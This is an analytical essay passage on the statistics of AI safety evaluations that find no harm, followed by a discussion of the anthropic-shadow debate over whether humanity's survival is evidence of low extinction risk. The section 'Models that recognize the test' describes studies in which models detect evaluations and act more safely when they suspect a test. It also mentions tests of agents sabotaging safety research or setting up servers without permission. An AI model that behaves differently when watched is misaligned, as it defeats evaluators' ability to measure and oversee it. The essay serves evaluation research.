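5. Has anyone removed failures from the record by redesigning the system? Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, observe that engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The current version then has a clean record however badly its predecessors did.
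6. How long has the new system itself run without a catastrophe, in the work it will go on doing? That exposure counts in full until the developer changes the system again.

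## Reading a safety test in which nothing went wrong

A new model has no record of its own when it is released, but tests let developers create exposure beforehand instead of waiting for accidents. Developers can send a model thousands of dangerous requests in a day, and nobody is hurt if it complies. A *clean test* is a safety evaluation in which no trial produced the harmful result the testers were looking for. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested four frontier models as coding assistants within an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

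### What 520 harmless answers prove

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what it means if a model gives no harmful answer to any of them. The exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the model's harm rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 would pass this test 59% of the time.

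To measure how far a clean test should change someone's mind, Kaur compares an unsafe model, with harm rate *p*, to an acceptable one, with a lower rate *s*. The likelihood ratio after *n* harmless answers is

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*))^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *s* is half that, 520 harmless answers give a ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially put the probability that the model was unsafe at 50% would lower it to 44%. The estimate changes so little partly because the two rates are close. But even if the acceptable model's rate were one in a million, the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability would only fall to 37%.

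The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is half that, an unsafe model is only 0.07 times as likely as an acceptable one to give no harmful answers. A 50% probability that the model is unsafe then falls to 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. At these rates, even a result with one harmful answer among the 520 would be evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model should have produced about five.

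The table gives the number of harmless answers needed for several standards of evidence, with the acceptable rate always half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe model's harm rate | To halve the odds that the model is unsafe | To make the unsafe model pass less than 5% of the time | To divide the odds by 10 | To divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
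| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000. If so, no developer could meet even the weakest standard in the bottom row. That limit looks too low, since some researchers now run a million automated trials. But running ten times as many tests moves the developer down only one more row.

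### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

Kaur derives the standard from what a mistake would cost. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one for no reason. Release is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are no more than 1/*L*, so the clean test has to bring the likelihood ratio down to

1 / (*L* × prior odds that the model is unsafe)

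A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts at even odds that the model is unsafe, needs a ratio of 0.01. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, reaching that ratio takes 9,204 harmless answers. If she had started with a 10% probability that the model was unsafe, about 4,800 would be enough.

Higher stakes require fewer extra tests than one might expect. If an unsafe release were a million times as bad as a delay, the regulator would need about 27,600 answers, three times as many, because each independent answer multiplies the odds again. This holds only if the test works. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test would have missed the problem entirely, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below about 0.001, however many prompts are added.

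### A test that safe and unsafe models both pass

A *red team* is a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave. A good one can learn far more per trial than a test that uses a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds by the same factor for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

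If the red team were so aggressive that it also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team. If a team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would provide no evidence. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a test good. Kaur chose the success rates here as illustrations; they are not measurements.

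Developers can estimate how often a procedure exposes unsafe models by trying it on a *positive control*, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. The inspector who tested parachutes with 70-kilogram dummies could have found her mistake by testing a parachute she knew was faulty. Estimating how often the procedure succeeds against acceptable models is harder, because someone must first establish that those models are acceptable. Kaur also warns against counting every message in a campaign as a trial, since an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

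### Near-copies of the same prompt

Prompts on a fixed list may not be independent either, since test writers often produce them by rewording a few templates. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent prompts.

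Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ was 0.1. The design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the test would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur calls this a rough correction and prefers a model in which each template has its own harm rate. The usual version of that model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of 0.82% in this example. If ρ were 1, all ten versions of a template would always give the same result, so there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

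Rewording a request can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, none of them meant to trick the model being tested. One request about spreading xenophobia had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the worst of its 25 rewordings had a 19% chance.

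Language models can give different answers to the same prompt because they choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test that tries each prompt once and finds no harmful answers can easily miss ones that a persistent user would eventually get.

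Running 10,000 trials per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it often gives harmful answers, collect those answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives an answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in 100,000, that answer counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer. The estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and a grader that can recognize harmful answers.

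Reports have to make clear whether they count prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. The share of prompts that would be flagged is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%. Readers cannot work out the share of harmful answers, which matters more to users, because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

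### Ten failures at each of four steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers without permission, take many steps. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so testers often divide it into milestones, set the agent up at each one, and see whether it reaches the next. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the meaning of a clean result depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

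In a published test, two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. A reanalysis calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results support a chance of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof extends that to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the results support the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

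If we assume for simplicity that every milestone is equally hard, 40 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per attempt, because at that rate the chance of 40 straight failures is still about 2.5% (0.912^40). An agent that loses everything when it fails needs four successes in a row, and the chance that four given attempts all succeed is at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. In 169 attempts, a run of four can begin at 166 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most about 166 in 16,600, or 1%.

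An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. Its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, but would be over 99.9% in 169. The same test result, with the same success rate at each step, is therefore compatible with almost certain failure or success. A coding agent that saves its files after each step is closer to the dangerous case.

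All these figures assume that the agent can't bypass a milestone and that, whatever happened earlier in the attempt, it is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared positions. The test checks neither assumption. Suppose 8.8% of campaigns begin with a lucky choice of tools that makes every step succeed, and all other campaigns fail. Attempts from a fresh start would succeed 8.8% of the time, which fits the forty failures just as well as before. But 8.8% of campaigns would complete the task, some in only four attempts.

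### Forecasting failures from near misses

Recording only that nothing went wrong in a test discards information about how close the model came to harmful behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the harmful behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

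The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* the method assumes

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *c* + *d* log *n*

The forecasting method estimates *c* and *d* by fitting a straight line to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000, which is the square root of one in a million. If the line is straight, each further factor of ten in rarity takes the square root again, so one query in 10,000 should be above 3%, and one in 100,000 above 18%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would very probably show no failures, yet the method predicts that wide use would turn up queries that often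 elicit the behavior.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models with requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, they came that close 72% of the time, and their forecasts were too low 34% of the time. To keep costs down, they mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, and they drew the small and large samples from the same source. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true probability were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

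The method did worse on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it on toxic prompts from a public collection of chats to forecast the highest chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method needs the line to stay straight beyond the data, and the small sample to include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The forecast does not account for a kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to turn up in use. They propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which worked in small experiments.

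In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted an attacker's success rate after 1,000 attempts per request from only 100 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers, moving step by step towards prompts that cause longer ones. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

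OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the new answers to forecast the model's behavior, then checked the forecasts after its release. For types of banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

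Williams and colleagues were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. Their worst forecast was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and there were 35.2. They also acknowledge that the method would usually miss very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

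### Models that recognize the test

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave differently, and current models often can tell. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

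Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference when GPT-5.2 judged its own transcripts. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. The researchers' simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, which is a strong argument for using them in tests.

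A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a possible test. But the episodes may have differed in other ways, and in one episode the model suspected a test, considered refusing, and went ahead anyway. Experiments that insert such suspicions into models' written reasoning, or delete them, have found only small effects. These experiments can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down, so Li and colleagues treat written remarks as a lower bound on recognition.

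Even so, the possibility weakens the evidence from a clean test. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test prompts, behaves perfectly on those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Its harm rate in the test is then a tenth of its real one, so the bound on its real harm rate from 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. If it recognizes 99% of them, the bound is 57%, and if it recognizes them all, the test gives no bound.

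More prompts would fix the problem in the first two cases but not in the last. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would recognize the whole test and behave well throughout. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below 0.2, however many harmless answers the model gives. A regulator who started at even odds and needed a ratio of 0.01 could never get the chance that the model is unsafe below about 17%. A positive control doesn't help if the control model is worse at spotting tests than the model being tested.

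A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it thinks the consequences aren't real. Either way, the evaluator may have to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often said that it was being tested.

### What to report beside "no harmful outputs observed"

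Kaur looked at nine public reports from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Developers could publish most of the missing information with little effort. The table uses an invented test of 520 prompts to show what a developer could report.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the developer counted | 520 prompts, one answer each, no harmful answers |
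| Upper bound and its confidence level | 0.57% of prompts, at 95% |
| Near-copies | 52 templates with a correlation of 0.1, which raises the bound to 0.82% |
| Harm the grader missed | The grader caught 80% of known harmful answers, which raises the bound to about 1% |
| Positive control | The same prompts drew 130 harmful answers from a model known to be unsafe |
| Strength of evidence | Likelihood ratio of 0.77 between harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, before these corrections |
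| Evidence required | A ratio of 0.01, because an unsafe release would cost 100 times as much as a delay and the prior odds were even |
| Test recognition | The model classified 95% of the test prompts and 5% of real conversations as tests |

Researchers have to state the confidence level because they choose different ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which measures rare mistakes in mathematics, rightly gives a range beside each error rate of zero, which is 0 to 0.00053% for tests of a million trials. The rule of three would make the upper end 0.0003%, so the paper must use a confidence level higher than the usual 95%.

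Developers can estimate how much harm their grader misses by testing it on known cases. The UK AI Security Institute did this with a cheating monitor, and treats the number of cases the monitor finds as a minimum. For a task with several steps, developers should also report how many attempts their safety claim covers and what the agent keeps after a failed attempt.

In the invented example, the developer has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 and needs 0.01, so the clean test falls far short of justifying release. For harms too rare for any affordable test to detect reliably, Kaur wants developers to say that a clean result cannot certify the model and to name the other evidence they rely on.

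## Asking whether survival itself biases the record

Testers can write up a safety test that goes badly wrong, but nobody would be left to write up human extinction. Anyone who checks whether AI has killed everyone will find that it hasn't, however dangerous AI has been. Some researchers conclude from this that survival can't be evidence of safety.

### Missing failures and missing observers

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Someone who judged self-driving cars only by the companies that still run them would leave out Uber and Cruise. She could correct the mistake by looking up the companies that failed, because plenty of people remember them.

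In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas gives another example. David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart, so he finds ten people aged 100 who follow it. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is worthless as evidence because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten followers of the diet at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas points out that the value of the evidence depends on how David chose the ten people.

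Extinction creates a further problem, *observer selection*, because it would leave nobody to check the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the problem its best-known name. The *anthropic shadow* is the past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no one alive to do so.

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given million years, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive one. On 1,000 planets like ours, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the past, only 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their history, even though the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that.

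If *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with the event in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This share falls further below *P* as the event gets deadlier. When *Q* is zero, no survivor finds the event in the past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

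They are mainly concerned with natural dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. If an object 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so they think the lack of such a crater is weak evidence of how often these objects arrive. They consider estimates safer when the evidence comes from sources other than the Earth's own history. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance that a passing star will disrupt the Earth's orbit by counting nearby stars.

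### The Earth's birthday and the age of humanity

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence unaffected by observer selection. For some dangers, they could use other planets and stars. None of the solar system's other planets has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and we would be here to notice if one had.

That doesn't work for *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached their part of the universe. If vacuum decay strikes a region once every τ years on average, the region's chance of lasting until time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). They multiplied the estimated rate of planet formation at each date by this chance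 to get the range of formation dates that observers should find.

The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed that late, so Tegmark and Bostrom rejected any shorter τ at 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence, they rejected any τ below 1.1 billion years. They note that these limits do not cover man-made disasters in general.

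Kent, who had criticized the collider estimates, replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that most catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, cannot affect a planet before it forms. If the danger begins only when the planet forms, young and old planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's formation date provides no evidence about the danger. This objection is right about asteroids but doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date mainly to assess the risk of vacuum decay.

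In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of humanity instead. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μ*t*), the same formula as for any other record without a catastrophe. They looked for the rates at which humanity would be very unlikely to have survived this long.

| Record | Chance of surviving that long at the bound | Bound on the yearly chance of natural extinction |
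|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked how far observer selection might have distorted these bounds. A species needs time to develop language, writing and science before it can study its own past, so any species that can study its past may find that it has a fairly long history. They tried several models of how this ability arises. If it arises by a single lucky step, however improbable, the bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at worst. The effect is small because, if species usually died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually early and would find a history of about 1,000 years, much shorter than our 200,000.

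The distortion becomes severe only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every species that can date its fossils will find that it has a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. If extinction struck every 10,000 years on average, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (they write 1 in 200 million, but e^−20 is smaller). Anyone who accepts such luck should also allow a small chance that some species develops science early. Their bounds also fit the fossil record of other mammals, whose extinctions had little effect on whether we would exist.

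### Thomas's coin, dog and Martian

Thomas argues that none of these corrections was needed, because survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. He starts with an example in which Jacob flips a coin 11 times and gets one head. That result has a 39% chance if the coin lands heads 1 time in 11, and a 0.54% chance if it lands heads half the time, so it favours 1 in 11 by a factor of 72.

Suppose Jacob has a dog that barks at 90% of heads and never at tails. He again gets one head in 11 flips, and the dog stays quiet. The dog had a 10% chance of staying quiet at one head, whatever the coin's bias, so getting one head and a quiet dog is ten times less likely than getting one head alone under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is still 72, so the dog's silence doesn't change what Jacob should infer about the coin.

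Jacob could also reason as Ćirković and colleagues do, but the table shows where that reasoning goes wrong. Among people with a fair coin and a silent dog, heads make up only about 1 in 11 flips on average, because people who got more heads probably heard barking. He might therefore multiply his observed frequency of heads by 5.5 and conclude that his coin is fair.

| What Jacob learns | Chance if heads come up 1 time in 2 | Chance if heads come up 1 time in 11 | Evidence |
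|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is silent for 11 flips | 0.14% | 39% | Favours 1 in 11 by 281 |
| There was one head, given the silence | 39% | 9.9% | Favours 1 in 2 by 3.9 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | Favours 1 in 11 by 72 |

Once Jacob knows that the dog was silent, seeing one head favours the fair coin, but the 11 flips without a bark were already much stronger evidence against it. The 5.5-fold correction includes the evidence in the middle row but leaves out the evidence in the row above. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

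The numbers are the same as in the volcano case if heads stand for eruptions and a bark stands for extinction. The remaining difference is that Jacob would have survived a bark. Thomas therefore imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth's history. She would have survived to see an eruption wipe out humanity on Earth, so she can reason exactly as Jacob does. Jack lives on Earth and would not have survived such an eruption. But he and Jill can share everything they know about past eruptions and the odds of surviving one, and both know that there are still people on Earth.

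The only remaining difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Whatever the true eruption rate, the facts they share leave each of them two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should be more likely at one rate than at another. So Jack should estimate the same risk as Jill. It would be very strange if they compared notes by radio, agreed on all the evidence about the Earth, and still estimated different risks of an eruption.

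The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Jack's history then contains no eruptions, and the longer it is, the more confident he should be that the rate is near zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, but so is an estimate of zero for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

If AI had killed everyone, no one would be alive to look at a clean record, so our present evidence is less likely if the risk was high. By contrast, the inspector learned nothing from seeing no failures among the parachutes that came down behind a hill, because her view would have been the same if every one had failed. Thomas uses a fishing net to show that being unable to observe something doesn't settle whether failing to observe it is evidence. Normally, a woman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones.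 But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught one.

### What was wrong with the 2019 correction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how likely humanity was to last until now, given that it lasted long enough to develop science. If science takes a fixed time *s*, their corrected likelihood is

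e^(−μ(*t* − *s*))

If *s* and *t* are both 200,000 years, this equals 1 for every extinction rate, so humanity's age seems to provide no evidence. Thomas objects that the calculation assumes humanity lasted until it developed science, which would have been very unlikely if the extinction rate were high.

He instead calculates the chance that humanity lasted until now and had developed science by now. That is

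*F*(*t*) × e^(−μ*t*)

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that a species develops science within *t* years if it lasts that long. *F*(*t*) doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare one rate with another. The original bounds of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 therefore need no correction.

Thomas finds a similar fault in Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation. Using all the evidence in their model raises the 95% limit for τ from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion, which is what the rule of three gives for the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang.

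### Where a defender can still resist

Thomas assumes that Jill should treat eruptions like coin flips, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live, and he admits that this step is open to dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether the number of people should matter. Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) discusses the two rival principles at the centre of that disagreement.

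The *self-sampling assumption* is that each of us should reason as though we were picked at random from all observers. Suppose you think it equally likely that 10 or 100 people will ever live, and then learn that you are the seventh person born. A random person has a 1 in 10 chance of being the seventh in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one, so you should favour the small world by 10 to 1. The *doomsday argument* is that, for this reason, being born early is evidence that few people will follow.

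The *self-indication assumption*, which Olum defends, is that your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. It makes the world of 100 people ten times as likely to begin with, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument.

Neither assumption supports the anthropic shadow in the simplest case. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worked through an example in a thread called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the same title as Thomas's paper. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and you think both equally likely. The world can last at most two years, with one person alive each year, and you find yourself in the second year. On either assumption, your belief in the higher risk should fall from 50% to 36%, as it would for any other evidence. Someone defending the anthropic shadow would have to keep it at 50%.

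If the world could last a third year, the self-sampling assumption gives 40% and the self-indication assumption still gives 36%. The higher figure comes from the doomsday argument, which concerns people who might live later, not unobservable catastrophes in the past.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already identified two other assumptions a defender would need. There must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and we must compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. In the two-year example, if there are vast numbers of planets, some will reach the second year whatever the risk. If you count yourself only among second-year observers, you were certain to find yourself in the second year, so surviving the first is no evidence about the risk, and the probability you assign to the higher risk stays at 50%. If you count yourself among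 everyone who ever lives on those planets, that probability falls to 41%.

The group an observer compares herself with is called her *reference class*. How to choose it remains an open problem, according to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026). Crisford asks whether ours should be observers 4.5 billion years into their planet's development, or perhaps 100,000 years after their species began to use language. Bostrom himself rejects the doomsday argument because its conclusion depends so heavily on this choice, and the same objection applies to the shadow. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that this kind of inference applies to anything that passes through a selection process, observer or not. That makes it harder to justify a rule that applies to Jack but not to Jacob and his dog.

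Crisford also uses a decision problem to argue that survival gives you information. You pick at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive, then must play again with either the same gun or the other one. If survival gave you no information, you wouldn't care which gun you used. But someone who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Jonas Moss, a commenter, had argued that survivors should calculate only with what a survivor could observe, but he later withdrew the argument.

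Some researchers accepted the shadow before Thomas's paper appeared. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimated that it shortens the time the Earth will remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. He added that a catastrophe might be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival gives us no reason to think a catastrophe is overdue.

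Observer selection does matter when we generalize from Earth to other planets. A reader of Thomas's paper pointed out that most planets cannot support life, and that we are not surprised to live on one that can. This makes the long history of life on Earth poor evidence that other planets are hospitable, but it is still good evidence that Earth is. We only need to know about Earth to estimate humanity's own risk.

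### Failed prophecies of doom

The shadow also comes up in arguments about past predictions. Ryan Briggs argued that people have often predicted the end of the world and always been wrong. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, replied that we could never have seen such a prediction come true, so for all we know doomsday preachers are very good at predicting.

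Crisford answered in the comments with the example of a coin and a tile that sometimes turns red after a head, much like Thomas's barking dog. The blogger asked him to imagine an assassin who kills everyone about to get more heads than average. This would bias the survivors' estimates, but the assassin must know the coin's true rate of heads to decide whom to kill. Survivors can therefore infer that the true rate is at least as high as the rate they saw. By contrast, whether a volcanic eruption kills everyone depends on the eruption and not on how the observed frequency of eruptions compares with the underlying rate.

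So failed predictions of extinction do count as evidence. Suppose there have been 100 serious ones. If each had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 38,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% per prediction. This assumes that the predictions were independent, but many were copied from one another. If they came from only five separate lines of thought, the bound would be 45%.

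Whether it applies to AI depends on how closely the new prediction resembles the old ones. Briggs said in the same comments that his main point was the resemblance between warnings about AI and religious prophecies of a messiah. Pessimists Archive compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who warned more than fifty years ago that overpopulation would bring doom and that "the end" would come within 15 years. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that a common social pattern is probably at work, because so many people have expected technology to destroy civilization and the ideas have spread in such similar ways. Such a pattern is a good reason to give little weight to alarm alone, but it doesn't refute the arguments of the people who are alarmed. The article also says that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

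Ehrlich's example also raises an ordinary selection problem. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complains that people pick one false alarm, such as an old panic about coffee, and infer that AI will be fine. Someone else could pick tobacco or leaded petrol, where people worried too little. Using the record fairly requires knowing how often warnings of a given kind come true, and Alexander doubts that anyone has worked this out. Predictions of mass death are easier to check than predictions of extinction because people survive to check them, and Alexander notes that plenty have come true. A sceptic who cites Ehrlich's failed famine predictions as evidence against the pessimists should also take the accurate predictions into account.

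### How much there is to correct for AI

The shadow applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers. If AI killed ten million people, billions would remain to report it. In Ćirković and colleagues' formula, an event that humanity is sure to survive has a *Q* of 1, so the share of survivors with the event in their past is *P* and needs no correction. The missing reports discussed earlier can still bias the record of such events, but people can look for those reports.

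The dispute hardly matters yet for extinction, because four years without extinction provide so little evidence. The earlier comparison of three theories did not account for the anthropic shadow, and the clean record lowered the estimated risk for the coming year from 4.2% to 3.5%. Someone who believed that survival can never count as evidence would return to 4.2%. She would also have to discard the 95% upper bound of 53% a year, which is too high to be much use.

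The dispute would matter far more after a long record. If Thomas is right, a century of AI without extinction would favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 10% by about 34,000 to 1. It would favour neither if survival is no evidence.

Humanity's 200,000-year record is long enough to bound the risk of extinction from natural causes, but almost none of it involved AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that they cannot offer a similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. They use nuclear war to show how much larger such dangers could be. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, his lower figure would put the risk of extinction that year at more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes.

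Near misses provide a further check, because people survive to observe them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked at the Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, the largest of the past two million years. Most species of great ape show no sign of a population collapse at the time, which counts against the idea that humanity survived by an extraordinary fluke. If AI had repeatedly come close to killing everyone, we might likewise expect some attempts to have killed millions before failing, and none has. This is evidence against theories on which AI disasters come in all sizes, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which predicts no near misses until AI is capable enough to succeed.

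## How nuclear engineers estimated accidents they had not seen

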